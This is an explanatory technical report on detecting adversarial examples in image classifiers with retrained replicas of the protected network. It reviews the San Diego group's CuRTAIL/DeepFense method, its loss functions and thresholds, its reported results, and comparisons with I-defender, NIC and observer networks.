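# Detecting adversarial inputs with a replica of the protected neural network

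## Adversarial examples, detectors and the idea of a replica

A neural network that sorts images into categories can give a wrong answer when someone deliberately makes a small change to an image. Some defences modify the network so that such changes no longer work. Others leave the network as it is and add a detector, a separate component that inspects each input and rejects suspicious ones. In one kind of detector, the defender copies the network, retrains the copy, runs it beside the original and uses the copy's internal responses to judge whether an input resembles the network's training data. A group at the University of California San Diego developed one such design, called Modular Robust Redundancy, in a series of papers between 2017 and 2020. Papers in this field call the protected network either the target model or the victim model. This report uses "target model" and calls the retrained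 copy the *replica*.

### From image to label

A classifier is a function from inputs to a fixed list of labels. *CuRTAIL*, by Rouhani, Samragh and colleagues, gives a small example of a network that reads the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 black-and-white images. Each image has 784 pixels, each a number between 0 and 1. The network's first layer has 300 units. Each unit multiplies every pixel by its own weight for that pixel, adds up the products, and replaces a negative sum with zero. The 300 resulting numbers are the layer's *activations*. A layer of 100 units then does the same to those 300 numbers, and a last layer turns the 100 results into ten scores, one for each digit. Finally, softmax rescales the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the digit with the largest number is the label.

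Even this tiny network has 266,200 weights (784 × 300 + 300 × 100 + 100 × 10). The training program sets them by running labelled images through the network, measuring the error with a loss function, calculating which way to change each weight to lower the loss, and moving each weight slightly in that direction. It repeats these steps many times. After training, the weights stay fixed, and each new image passes through the network once, from the first layer to the last.

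Activations in a network's middle layers tend to fall into groups, even though nobody specifies what they should mean. In the 2018 article *Safe Machine Learning and Defeating Adversarial Attacks*, Rouhani, Samragh and colleagues plot the second-to-last layer of a digit classifier and show that images of the same digit cluster together. A defender can use such clusters to measure how far a new input lies from the cluster of the class that the network assigned to it.

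### What an adversarial example is

The 2018 article opens with a photograph of a stop sign that a traffic-sign classifier labels correctly. When an attacker adds a faint pattern to the pixels, the classifier labels the picture as a yield sign, although a driver would still see a stop sign. The altered picture is an *adversarial example*. Rouhani and colleagues require that the model classify the original correctly and the altered version incorrectly, and that a person be unable to perceive the alteration. Requiring a correct label for the original excludes ordinary mistakes, which the model makes without an attacker.

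Finding the pattern takes much the same calculation as training. Training looks for the change in each weight that lowers the loss; the attacker looks for the change in each pixel that raises it. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

Here x is the original image, L is the loss, and ε is the amount by which each pixel changes. With ε = 0.1, every pixel gets lighter or darker by a tenth of the full range, in whichever direction increases the loss. Each change is small, but hundreds of coordinated changes add up in the network's weighted sums, and each layer may amplify the disturbance from the previous one. If three layers can each double it, the output may shift by up to eight times the original disturbance. Other attacks take more steps and change the image less. The Jacobian saliency map attack alters only a limited share of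 the pixels, chosen because the output is most sensitive to them, while DeepFool and the attack of Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner search for the smallest possible overall change.

In practice, researchers are least strict about the condition that people cannot perceive the change. The CuRTAIL experiments on MNIST use values of ε up to 0.5, and the largest value moves each pixel by half the distance from black to white. A person would also notice the change that a detector catches in such an image.

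In one of their MNIST tests, Rouhani and colleagues found that most of the adversarial examples that escaped detection were either fives that the network classified as threes or fours that it classified as nines, drawn so ambiguously that a human reader might make the same mistake. They want a stricter definition of adversarial examples that would separate these digits from malicious inputs. That seems reasonable, though the choice of definition would also raise or lower the detector's score.

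### Robust models and detectors

In their survey of attacks and defences, Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) distinguish robust classification from anomaly detection. A robust classifier should give the right answer despite the alteration, such as labelling the doctored stop sign "stop". The usual method is to generate adversarial examples and train the network on them with their correct labels. Rouhani and colleagues object that this fits the network to the attacks used in training and gives only partial protection against others. They also cite research that found a trade-off between robustness and accuracy on ordinary inputs.

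A detector only reports that something is wrong with the picture, without recovering the word "stop". The surrounding system must then decide how to respond, such as by slowing the car down or calling in a person. The advantage is that the defender does not have to change the target model. The San Diego group emphasizes this and says that its method does not reduce the target's accuracy. That is true of the answers the target gives, but when the detector rejects a legitimate input, the user gets no answer, so the loss appears in the detector's false alarms instead of the model's error rate.

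The replicas in these papers never train on adversarial examples. They learn what legitimate data look like and flag inputs that deviate, so they are not tied to any particular attack. But they may also flag legitimate inputs that are unusual, such as a photograph of a stop sign in heavy snow.

### Measuring a detector

A detector typically scores how suspicious each input is and rejects those that score above a *threshold*. The *detection rate* is the share of adversarial inputs it rejects, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of legitimate inputs it rejects. The table shows invented counts for a detector that receives 100 adversarial and 1,000 legitimate inputs.

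| Reject above a score of | Adversarial inputs rejected | Legitimate inputs rejected | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 10 | 60% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 80 | 50 | 80% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 150 | 90% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 97 | 400 | 97% | 40% |

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more legitimate inputs. To compare detectors without first agreeing on a threshold, researchers plot the detection rate against the false-positive rate for all thresholds and report the area under the curve, or *AUC*. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate one. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. Joining the four points of the table with straight lines, starting where both rates are zero and ending where both are 100%, gives an AUC of about 0.94.

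An AUC of 0.94 is less impressive than it sounds, because well over half of that area comes from the part of the curve where the detector rejects more than 40% of legitimate inputs, and hardly anyone would run it there. The CuRTAIL results show how sharply false positives can rise with the detection rate. Against the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories, the detector of Rouhani and colleagues catches 90% of adversarial examples at a false-positive rate of 8.1%. Catching 95% raises the false-positive rate to 21.1%, and catching 98% raises it to 62.9%.

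Neither rate depends on how common attacks are, but in use their frequency strongly affects what share of alarms are false. Suppose that one input in a thousand is adversarial and the detector from the table runs with its threshold at 0.7. Out of 100,000 inputs, it stops 80 of the 100 attacks and 4,995 of the 99,900 legitimate inputs, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real attacks.

### What the attacker knows

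A detection rate means little without a description of the attacker. The 2018 article by Rouhani and colleagues classifies attackers by what they know. A *white-box* attacker knows the learning algorithm, the target's architecture, the defence mechanism, and the parameters of both the target and the detector. A *grey-box* attacker knows all of this except the parameters. A *black-box* attacker knows none of it and can only submit inputs and read the outputs, changing the input slightly each time to see how the output changes.

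Even a single research group can use these terms inconsistently. CuRTAIL defines them by access to the learning algorithm, architecture, parameters and training data, and leaves out the defence. *DeepFense* (Rouhani, Samragh and colleagues, 2017) uses "black-box" for a setting in which the attacker is unaware of the defence. This looser usage probably explains why the 2018 article labels its AUC scores as black-box results, although its attacks include the fast gradient sign method, which uses the gradient of the target's loss and so requires the target's parameters. The attacker in those experiments therefore seems to have had complete knowledge of the target and none of the replicas. This is an easy test for a detector because the attacks are not designed to avoid detection.

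An *adaptive attack* is designed to get past a known defence, so the altered image must fool the target and also keep the detector's score below the threshold. A white-box attack isn't necessarily adaptive, because an attacker may know every parameter of a detector and still run a standard attack that ignores it. Adaptive attacks have defeated earlier defences. The 2018 article mentions MagNet, which used auxiliary networks to move altered images back towards normal ones. Carlini and Wagner designed an attack specifically against MagNet and succeeded with only about 37% more distortion than the undefended network required. *DeepFense* therefore names the adaptive white-box attacker as the one a defence must withstand. When the defence uses several replicas, this attacker has to mislead all of them at once.

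Adversarial examples sometimes *transfer*, meaning that an example made against one model also fools another that wasn't used to make it. An attacker without the target's parameters can exploit this by making an image against a substitute model and sending it to the real system. Transfer also matters when defending a network with a copy of itself, since one would expect two nearly identical networks to misclassify the same images.

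### The replica

Comparing the target with an exact copy would not reveal an adversarial input, because both networks would produce the same activations and the same wrong label. To be useful as a detector, the replica has to be retrained. In CuRTAIL, the replicas have the target's structure and start from its weights, but they are retrained with a loss function that draws the activations of each class into a tight cluster at one chosen layer. An input that lies far from its cluster then stands out. Rouhani and colleagues call such a replica a latent defender.

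The San Diego group hypothesises that attackers find a network's errors in sparse regions of its activation space, and therefore expects adversarial examples to lie far from the centre of their assigned class. Labelled data are limited and the space is enormous, so training leaves large regions nearly empty, and nothing has corrected the network's behaviour there. The CuRTAIL paper also attributes adversarial examples to the way successive layers amplify small disturbances. Detection does not depend on the cause, as long as adversarial examples land in the sparse regions. In the group's MNIST experiment with the fast gradient sign method, adversarial examples generally lay farther from that centre than legitimate digits did, even in the target's own second-to-last layer.

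The reason for making the detector a copy of the target is less obvious, since any other network could also learn what normal data look like. *DeepFense* argues that a defender with the same architecture is well placed to address the target's particular weaknesses. This rationale is plausible, but using a replica could also make the detector less effective if it inherits some of those weaknesses.

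The idea first appeared in a 2017 preprint that has carried two titles. The December 2017 version, *CuRTAIL*, introduces Modular Robust Redundancy and a way to rank layers by their sensitivity to disturbances. *DeepFense*, the version Rouhani and colleagues published at the International Conference on Computer-Aided Design, focuses more on speed and runs the replicas on programmable chips beside the target. Javaheripi, Samragh and colleagues (2020) returned to the older title for the journal version.

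There is also a University of California patent, US 11526601. Patent Leaderboard's list of Farinaz Koushanfar's patents gives its title as "Detection and prevention of adversarial deep learning" and its issue date as 13 December 2022, and names four members of the San Diego group as inventors. According to a paraphrase by PatentPC, a commercial website, the patent describes defender models that share the target's structure, its parameters, or both, and that sit at one or more of its layers. If the paraphrase is accurate, the patent describes a broader range of models than the papers do, since it would include a network with the target's architecture and freshly trained weights. The paraphrase doesn't establish what the patent protects, which depends on the wording of its claims.

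Some writers would call the replica a *shadow model*, but privacy researchers use that term for an attacker's tool. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in a model's training data. The attacker trains shadow models to imitate the target, using data of the attacker's own choosing, and observes how their outputs differ between records they were trained on and records they were not. The attacker then looks for the same difference in the target's outputs to infer whether the target was trained on the record. In the defensive sense, the defender runs a shadow model alongside the target to guard it. The defender owns the target and can copy its parameters, whereas the attacker in membership inference usually has to imitate the target without access to them.

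## Turning a copy of the network into a detector

A latent defender works only if adversarial examples land far from the cluster of their assigned class. The San Diego group hypothesizes that they do, because they fall in regions of activation space that training data rarely reach.

### Regions that training data rarely reach

Rouhani and colleagues illustrate the hypothesis with two classes of points on a plane that a single coordinate can separate. Suppose class A lies around (−1, 0) and class B around (1, 0). The horizontal coordinate x tells the classes apart, and the vertical coordinate y hardly varies. Training could equally produce the rule "B if x > 0" or the rule "B if x − 0.5y > 0", because both label every training point correctly. Under the second rule, an attacker can take the B point (1, 0) and raise y to 3. Now x − 0.5y is −0.5 and the label changes to A, although x has not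 changed. Training did not correct this rule, because no training point had such a large y.

More dimensions leave much more room for such moves. Dividing the range of each unit in a 100-unit layer into two halves, low and high, gives 2¹⁰⁰ combinations (about 10³⁰). The 60,000 training digits of MNIST can occupy at most 60,000 of them. In their 2018 article, Rouhani and colleagues conclude that covering the whole space with data is impractical. They propose instead to estimate whether an input comes from the part of the space that the training data covered.

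A new, ordinary digit may also land on a combination that no training digit produced, so checking for empty combinations alone would be a poor test. The detector must therefore measure how near an input lies to the training data, and the retraining described below is meant to make that measure more reliable.

Other researchers assumed that the shape of the decision boundary makes networks vulnerable, and tried to defend them by smoothing it. Rouhani and colleagues object that a slightly larger change still moves an image across a smoothed boundary. The two explanations are compatible. In the example on the plane, the slanted boundary is the weakness, and the lack of data explains why training didn't correct it.

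The evidence for the hypothesis comes mostly from attacks that do not use the density of the data. They are designed to find a small change that produces a wrong label, and nothing in their calculations moves the altered image towards typical members of the wrong class. The experiments therefore show where these attacks place altered images, but they cannot rule out adversarial examples in well-populated regions, which an attacker might find by searching for them. Rouhani and colleagues make a much stronger claim in the 2018 article, where they conjecture that information about density could make a model arbitrarily robust. That would require adversarial examples in well-populated regions to be absent or very hard to reach.

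### Copying and retraining the target

The defender first copies the target with all its parameters and chooses a hidden layer to monitor, which is the second-to-last layer in the group's main experiments. At that point in the copy, the defender inserts an L2 normalisation layer, which divides the list of activations by its length (the square root of the sum of the squares). Both (3, 4), which has length 5, and (30, 40), which has length 50, become (0.6, 0.8). Every input's normalised activations therefore lie on a sphere of radius 1, and those of any two inputs are at most 2 apart.

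Rouhani and colleagues say that normalisation partly removes the effect of overfitting to particular training samples. But because it preserves only the proportions between the activations, an input that barely activates the layer becomes indistinguishable from one that activates it strongly in the same pattern.

Next, the defender retrains the copy on the legitimate training data. The usual classification loss L stays in place, and the defender adds a new expression to it:

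L′ = L + γ · [ ‖Cʸ − f(x)‖² − Σ(i≠y) ‖Cⁱ − f(x)‖² + Σ(i) (‖Cⁱ‖ − 1)² ]

Here f(x) is the normalised list of activations for the input x, y is the correct class, and Cⁱ is the centre of class i. Before retraining, each centre is the average of its class. During retraining, the program adjusts the centres together with the network's weights.

The expression in brackets has three terms. One, ‖Cʸ − f(x)‖², is the squared distance from f(x) to the centre of its own class, and reducing it makes each cluster tighter. Another subtracts the squared distances to all the other centres, so the loss falls as f(x) moves away from the wrong classes. The third penalises centres whose distance from the origin differs from 1.

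Without the length term, training could lower the loss without improving the clusters. Suppose two classes have centres (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an input of the second class lies at (0.28, 0.96). Its squared distance is 0.08 to its own centre and 1.44 to the other, so the pull and push terms sum to −1.36. If the centres move out to (10, 0) and (0, 10) while the input stays where it is, the squared distances become 81.8 and 95.4, and the sum falls to −13.6. At a length of 100 it is −136. The loss keeps falling as the centres move further out, although the network has learned nothing. The length term prevents this because, with both centres at length 10, it adds 2 × 9² = 162 to the loss, far more than the reduction of about 12.2 from moving them.

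Rouhani and colleagues say that this term ensures that the centres lie on the unit sphere, but the formula only pulls them towards it. In the two-class example, if the centres keep their directions, the sum is smallest when their length is 1.34. With ten equally common classes, each centre is the wrong one for nine tenths of the training images, which all push it outwards. If the activations stay fixed, the sum is then smallest when the centres are at least five times the intended length. Training may well stop long before the centres reach that length, because the new expression has a small weight and the learning rate is low. The discrepancy also matters less because the defender re-estimates each class's average before setting a threshold.

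The group sets γ to 0.01 for all its networks, which keeps the new term small relative to the classification loss. It trains the copy with the target's optimiser at one tenth of the target's learning rate, because the copied weights are already good and large steps might spoil them. The defender has to train the copy only once, before deploying the system.

Rouhani and colleagues call the method unsupervised, meaning that the training data contain no adversarial examples. But the retraining uses the correct class of every legitimate image, since the class determines which centre the loss pulls the image towards. A defender who has the target's parameters but no labelled data could not use the method as described.

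### From clusters to a threshold

After retraining, the defender fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's activations to describe how they spread around their average. If the spread were the same in every direction, the logarithm of the probability density at distance d from the average would be a constant minus d²/(2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation. A limit on the density would then be equivalent to a limit on the distance.

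Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. Rouhani and colleagues therefore use high-dimensional discriminant analysis, a statistical method that splits the space for each class into two parts, the few directions in which its data mostly vary and all the directions at right angles to them. The method estimates a spread for each part. If the standard deviation is 0.2 in the first part and 0.02 in the second, a displacement of 0.1 is half a standard deviation in the first part and five in the second, even though the plain distance is the same.

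The user sets the cut-off with the *security parameter*, the percentage of a class's legitimate training samples that the boundary leaves outside. With 1,000 training images in a class and a setting of 5%, for example, the user can sort the images by distance from their centre and place the threshold so that the 50 farthest lie beyond it. A higher setting tightens the boundary, so the detector rejects more attacks but also more legitimate inputs. The setting affects only the cut-off, so the user can change it later without retraining the replica.

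The actual false-positive rate can exceed the security parameter. In an MNIST test with a single replica, Rouhani and colleagues measured false-positive rates of 2.9% at a setting of 1% and 6.9% at a setting of 5%. A likely reason is that retraining had tightened the clusters around the same images that were later used to set the threshold, and new images fit those clusters less closely. A defender who needs a particular false-positive rate would do better to set the threshold on legitimate data not used in the retraining.

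When the system is running, each input goes through both the target and the replica. The target predicts a class, and the detector compares the replica's activations at the chosen layer with the cluster for that class. The test does not use any label the replica might produce.

### A worked example with two classes

In an invented example of the comparison, the replica's chosen layer has two units, so normalised activations lie on a circle of radius 1. The centre of the first class is (1, 0), the centre of the second is (0, 1), and the threshold for both is a plain distance of 0.45.

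| Activations in the replica | Label from the target | Distance to that class's centre | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | second class | √(0.6² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.63 | reject |
| (0.28, 0.96) | second class | √(0.28² + 0.04²) ≈ 0.28 | accept |
| (0.28, 0.96) | first class | √(0.72² + 0.96²) = 1.20 | reject |

The input at (0.6, 0.8) is 0.89 away from the first centre and closer to the second. If the detector only picked the nearest centre, it would agree with the target and raise no alarm. It rejects the input because members of the second class are rarely as far from the second centre as this input is. On this circle, a threshold of 0.45 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, and the input is about 37 degrees from the second centre.

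The other two rows have identical activations but different labels. If the target assigns the input to the second class, the activations look typical. If an attack has caused the target to assign the input to the first class while the replica's activations stayed near the second centre, the mismatch reveals the attack.

The detector misses an attack that also shifts the replica's activations. If the replica maps an altered picture of the first class to (0.28, 0.96) and the target labels it as the second class, the detector accepts it. Rouhani and colleagues anticipate this attack and give three reasons why it should be hard. The loss pushes the clusters apart, so the activations must move farther to get from one to another. An attacker may also have to mislead several replicas at once, and the defense separately checks the image itself. These measures make the attack harder but still possible.

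### Checking the image itself

That separate check is the *input defender*, which examines small square patches of the image and contains no copy of the target. For each class, it learns a dictionary of 225 typical patches that can be added together in different proportions to reproduce others. The group samples 30 patches from every training image, measuring 7 × 7 pixels for MNIST, 8 × 8 for CIFAR-10 and 16 × 16 for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from the web.

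To learn the dictionary, the program minimises

½ ‖Z − DV‖² + β ‖V‖₁

where the columns of Z are the patches, D is the dictionary, and V lists how much of each entry goes into each patch. The first part penalises bad reconstructions. The second adds up the absolute sizes of the numbers in V and so favours recipes that use few entries. With few entries available per patch, the dictionary can reproduce the strokes and edges that are common in its class, but it tends to lose an attacker's added pattern.

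For a new image, the input defender takes the dictionary of the class that the target predicted, rebuilds the image patch by patch and measures how much the result differs from the original. The measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(MAX) − 10 log₁₀(MSE)

MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared error. With pixels between 0 and 1, an MSE of 0.001 gives 30 decibels and an MSE of 0.01 gives 20, so a low value means a poor reconstruction. The group sets the limit low enough to accept every training image and rejects any input whose value falls below it.

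In tests with the fast gradient sign method on MNIST, Rouhani and colleagues found that the input defender helped with relatively large changes, above roughly ε = 0.25, while the latent defender could also detect very small ones. This is to be expected, because a large change spoils the reconstruction, but a small one leaves the patches almost intact and becomes detectable only after the layers have amplified it.

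In the December 2017 experiments, Rouhani and colleagues rejected an image if either defender flagged it. The input defender improved detection most against the fast gradient sign method, which made larger changes than the other attacks they tried. The input defender would therefore help least against an attacker who keeps the changes imperceptible.

### Choosing the layer

The December 2017 version of *CuRTAIL* builds a replica in the same way but first ranks the target's layers by sensitivity. Rouhani and colleagues define a layer's instability as the largest possible ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. For a fully connected layer, this ratio cannot exceed the norm of the weight matrix, which measures how much the matrix can stretch a list of numbers. A disturbance reaches this limit only if it points in the direction that the matrix stretches most.

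To compare layers, they calculate a *spectral energy factor*:

SEF = |e₁| / (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|)

The numbers e₁ to eₙ, which the group calls eigenvalues, measure how strongly the matrix stretches in its main directions, from strongest to weakest. A layer with the values 8, 1 and 1 scores 0.8, and a layer with 3, 3, 2 and 2 scores 0.3. The defender would put a replica at the 0.8 layer first, then add as many others as the time available for each input allows. By default, the scores also determine each layer's weight in the combined verdict, so the weights here would be about 0.73 and 0.27.

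The factor measures how uneven the stretching is, not how strong it is. If all the weights in the first layer were divided by ten, its values would become 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The layer would then shrink every disturbance, but its factor would still be 0.8. So a layer could rank first yet contribute little to the amplification the group wants to find.

Rouhani and colleagues do not use the ranking to choose between hidden layers, so their experiments do not show whether it picks good layers. For reasons of space, they test only two checkpoints, one at the input and one at the last hidden layer. They conclude that a single latent defender was enough against the attacks they tried.

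In the December version, the defenders sit at different layers, and each has its own statistical model, also called a dictionary. In a later revision, Rouhani and colleagues place up to 16 latent defenders at the second-to-last layer. They still list measures of layer sensitivity among their contributions, but the method they describe no longer ranks the layers. They also add tests against an attacker who knows the defence.

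### Results against attackers unaware of the defence

The later revision confirms that the attacker in its main tests knows everything about the target but does not know about the defence. The group tried the four attacks described earlier and the basic iterative method, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in many small steps. On MNIST, each step changed a pixel by 0.001 or 0.002, and the attack took between 5 and 100 steps.

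The 2018 article gives the same AUC scores as the revision. They come from latent defenders alone, without the input check.

| Attack | MNIST, 16 replicas | CIFAR-10, 16 replicas | ImageNet subset, 1 replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.996 | 0.911 | 0.881 |
| Jacobian saliency map attack | 0.995 | 0.966 | not tested |
| DeepFool | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.908 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.989 | 0.929 | 0.907 |
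| Basic iterative method | 0.994 | 0.907 | 0.820 |

On MNIST the separation is nearly perfect. On the ImageNet subset, the lowest score means that in 18% of random pairs the detector rates the legitimate photograph as more suspicious than the adversarial one. The group also used one replica there instead of 16, to save computation, so the larger images may not be the reason for the weaker result. Computation also explains the missing score, since Rouhani and colleagues report that the saliency map attack took more than 20 minutes to produce one adversarial photograph on a fast graphics card.

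On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, DeepFool is easier to detect than the fast gradient sign method, even though its changes are subtler. DeepFool stops soon after the label changes, which probably leaves the image in the thinly populated space between two clusters. Methods that follow the gradient for a fixed distance may move the image further into the wrong class, closer to the centre that the detector uses for comparison.

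The results for the Carlini and Wagner attack fit this explanation. The attack's confidence setting determines how far the wrong class must score above the others. On ImageNet, Rouhani and colleagues kept the setting below 1, and the AUC was almost equal to DeepFool's. On CIFAR-10, they used settings from 10 to 70, and the AUC was 0.031 below DeepFool's. They did not test this explanation, and the data sets differ in other ways. If it is right, though, the AUCs depend partly on how far the attackers chose to push inputs toward the wrong class.

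The December 2017 tests, in which Rouhani and colleagues combined one latent defender with the input defender, give a better idea of how many false alarms a user would face. To detect 95% of adversarial examples, they had to accept false-positive rates of 4.2% to 5.9% on MNIST, 14.9% to 21.1% on CIFAR-10 and 7.9% to 26.8% on the ImageNet subset, depending on the attack. The CIFAR-10 figures are hard to reconcile with the conclusion that one latent defender is enough, unless users can tolerate losing every fifth or sixth legitimate image.

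One entry in those results must be wrong. For the fast gradient sign method on MNIST, the reported false-positive rate is 12.4% at 98% detection and 2.84% at 99%. Moving the threshold to catch more attacks cannot reduce false alarms, so the second figure may be a misprint for 28.4%.

These rates do not convert directly into the AUC scores because the group changed several things between the two sets of tests. It replaced the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and reduced the largest change made by the fast gradient sign method from 0.5 to 0.2 on MNIST and from 0.5 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10. The later tests are fairer in this respect because they leave out the most visible changes.

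These results all date from 2018 or earlier and come from small or old-fashioned networks. MNIST digits are 28 × 28 pixels, and CIFAR-10 photographs are 32 × 32. The ImageNet test used a network modelled on AlexNet, a 2012 design, and only ten categories, including black swan, paper towel and water tower, instead of the usual 1,000. The 2020 journal version uses the same three data sets, according to its abstract. With all the ImageNet categories, retraining would have to separate a thousand clusters at a single layer, many of them for closely related animals, and the published scores give little indication of how well that would work.

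## What a copy adds to reading the original's own layers

A defender who runs the target can usually read its activations at any layer and measure distances there without a second network. A replica can add something only if it differs from the target in its weights or in where it runs.

### Why an exact copy gives no new information

Let fₖ(x) be the target's activations at layer k for the input x, and gₖ(x) those of a copy with the same architecture and weights. Both networks perform the same arithmetic on the same numbers, so gₖ(x) = fₖ(x) at every layer and for every input. If a detector computes a score s from the copy's activations, such as the distance to a class centre, then s(gₖ(x)) = s(fₖ(x)), so the defender could have computed the same score from the target. The two networks also output the same label for every input.

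Any processing the defender applies to the copy's activations works equally well on the target's own. For example, the defender can divide the target's activations by their length, fit a Gaussian distribution to them and set a percentile threshold.

The only exception is rounding. Different chips may add up a long sum in a different order and get results that differ in the last digits. If the two highest class scores are 4.2000001 and 4.2000000, that difference can change the label. But this can happen with any near-tie, whether or not the input is adversarial, so a changed label is weak evidence of an attack.

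### Hardware, access and retraining

Moving the copy to separate hardware changes the timing but not the scores. When replicas run beside the target, as in the *DeepFense* design of Rouhani and colleagues, only the final comparison has to wait for the target's label. Sending the input to a copy on another machine may also take less data than sending the target's activations. One hidden layer mentioned in *NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019) has 802,816 units, while a 224 × 224 colour photograph contains 150,528 numbers. Later layers are usually much smaller, so this advantage is weaker for a detector that reads only the end of the network.

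An exact copy on separate hardware would also give different outputs from the target if someone had altered the target's stored weights. This is a useful check on the machine, but it does not detect adversarial inputs.

A copy is more valuable when the deployed network outputs only a label. Suppose a camera contains a classifier on a sealed chip. The manufacturer has the weights, so it can run the same network on a server and read every layer there. Those activations match the ones hidden inside the chip, as long as the manufacturer keeps the two versions identical and gives both the same image, cropped and scaled in the same way. A customer who has only the camera cannot make this copy, because that requires the weights.

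Of these changes, only retraining can make the activations themselves more informative. The defender could retrain the target with the clustering loss, but this might change its answers. Retraining a copy avoids that risk, as does training a small extra network, or *head*, on top of the target's frozen layers. Unlike a head, a full replica also lets the defender change the layers below the one being monitored.

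Those lower layers can matter because a network discards information as it processes an image. If a ReLU unit's weighted sum is −1 for one image and −5 for another, the unit outputs zero for both. If all the other outputs of that layer also match, no head reading a later layer can distinguish the images. A replica could learn different weights for that unit and preserve the difference, but a detector that reads an earlier layer of the target could also detect it.

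### How much retraining helps

The San Diego group's evidence for retraining comes from the MNIST experiment in its 2018 article. Adversarial digits tended to lie farther than legitimate ones from their assigned centre even in the target's own second-to-last layer, but Rouhani and colleagues warn that a threshold on this distance would cause many false alarms. They expect few false alarms in the same layer of one retrained copy, where the classes formed well-separated clusters.

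The article shows this in two histograms and gives no AUC for the target's own layer, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The copy is retrained, but it also normalises its activations, unlike the target. Some of the improvement could come from normalisation alone, which does not require a copy. A fairer test would normalise the target's activations too, fit the same distributions to them and compare both detectors at the same false-positive rate.

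A 2018 detector called I-defender nearly supplies the missing half of that test, because it applies almost the same check as the latent defender to the original network. In *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks by Modeling the Intrinsic Properties*, Zheng and Hong run the training images through the trained target network and fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to each class's hidden activations. They use only the fully connected layers, because activations in convolutional layers depend on where things appear in the picture and are harder to model. I-defender rejects an input if its activations are too improbable for the class the target assigned.

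On MNIST, I-defender's AUC against the fast gradient sign method was 0.964 at ε = 0.1, 0.988 at 0.2 and 0.993 at 0.3. The San Diego group's 16 replicas had an AUC of 0.996 with changes of up to 0.2. The experiments used different targets, and Zheng and Hong made their adversarial images on a substitute network, so the difference in AUC does not show how much retraining helps. Still, at least on handwritten digits, a good detector can be built from the original network's own layers alone.

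I-defender did less well on CIFAR-10. With a threshold that kept 95% of the training data, its scores against attackers who knew only the target ranged from 79% to 88%. Zheng and Hong call these scores AUC, but they report different values for different thresholds, and an AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. The scores are probably accuracies on equal numbers of legitimate and adversarial images, so they are not comparable with the replicas' AUCs of 0.907 to 0.966.

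### The replica as a proxy

Retraining makes the replica's activations only a proxy for the target's, because gₖ(x) no longer equals fₖ(x) once the weights change. If retraining has moved an ordinary photograph away from its cluster, the detector will reject it even though the target handles it normally. An attack may also disturb the target badly but hardly affect the replica.

The detector can still catch such an attack, because an image that stays near the centre of its true class in the replica is far from the centre of the class that the target wrongly assigns. Rouhani and colleagues report that attacks made against the target do not transfer to the replicas, except for those on ambiguous digits. If so, the detector may work partly because the replica is a poor proxy for the target. High scores would then be evidence that the two networks disagree, and weaker evidence that adversarial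 examples fall in sparse regions of the target's activation space. Counting how many detected images stay near their true class in the replica would help separate the two explanations.

The further retraining moves the replica from the target, the worse a proxy it becomes. Zheng and Hong argue that two networks with the same architecture can have very different hidden states if they are trained separately. In their experiments, attacks tuned to evade one network's detector had little effect on the other's. A replica should stay closer to its target than two separately trained networks are to each other, since it starts from the target's weights and trains at a tenth of the learning rate. But the clustering loss is designed to rearrange the monitored layer, so normal activations in the replica do not guarantee normal activations in the target. An engineer investigating why a car classified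 a stop sign as a yield sign would need the target's own activations.

### Earlier detectors that read the target

Ma and colleagues compare their detector, NIC, to the checks that programmers put into software to catch impossible values or unexpected jumps between parts of a program. NIC checks the values in each layer with a one-class support vector machine, an algorithm that draws a boundary around examples of a single kind, here the activations of legitimate inputs.

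The method also checks whether the predictions from consecutive layers are consistent. For each layer, the defender freezes the target network up to that layer and trains a new softmax layer on top to predict the final label. Another one-class model then learns which pairs of consecutive predictions legitimate inputs produce. In an example with birds, bats and dogs, "bat" at one layer and "bird" at the next is plausible because the animals share features such as wings, but "dog" followed by "bird" is suspicious. A final one-class model combines all the checks.

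NIC detected every adversarial image from the standard gradient attacks on MNIST, with false-positive rates of 2.5% to 3.8%. On CIFAR-10 it detected over 90% at false-positive rates of about 4%. On ImageNet its detection rates were also mostly above 90%, but it rejected 7.2% to 14.6% of legitimate images. Ma and colleagues used only 100 adversarial images for each attack and model, so a detector that misses 2% of attacks could easily get a perfect score. Even so, the CIFAR-10 results compare well with the San Diego group's first tests, in which detecting 95% of attacks meant rejecting 14.9% to 21.1% of legitimate images. The targets and attack settings differed, but the comparison doesn't suggest that a detector needs a replica to do well against standard attacks.

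Observer networks are partway between reading the original's layers and copying them. Sivamani, Sahay and El Gamal (2020), in *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks*, attach four detectors to a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier. Each detector takes the output of one block of the target and passes it through new layers with the same architecture as the blocks that follow. The detector nearest the input therefore repeats most of the network's architecture, while the one nearest the output has two small layers. The system rejects an image if at least two detectors flag it.

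On CIFAR-10, this caught 97.5% of images from the fast gradient sign method, 94.2% from DeepFool, and about 85% from each of the Carlini and Wagner attack and projected gradient descent, an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method. On MNIST, the rates ranged from 89.1% to 99.5%. At most 12 of 10,000 legitimate images set off a false alarm.

The smallest of the four detectors did best against every attack on both data sets. Against projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10, it caught 82.4%, while the one that rebuilt most of the network caught 69.5%. This suggests that a few new layers in the right place can detect more than a near-copy of the network, but the detectors also read different layers, so the results don't isolate the effect of size.

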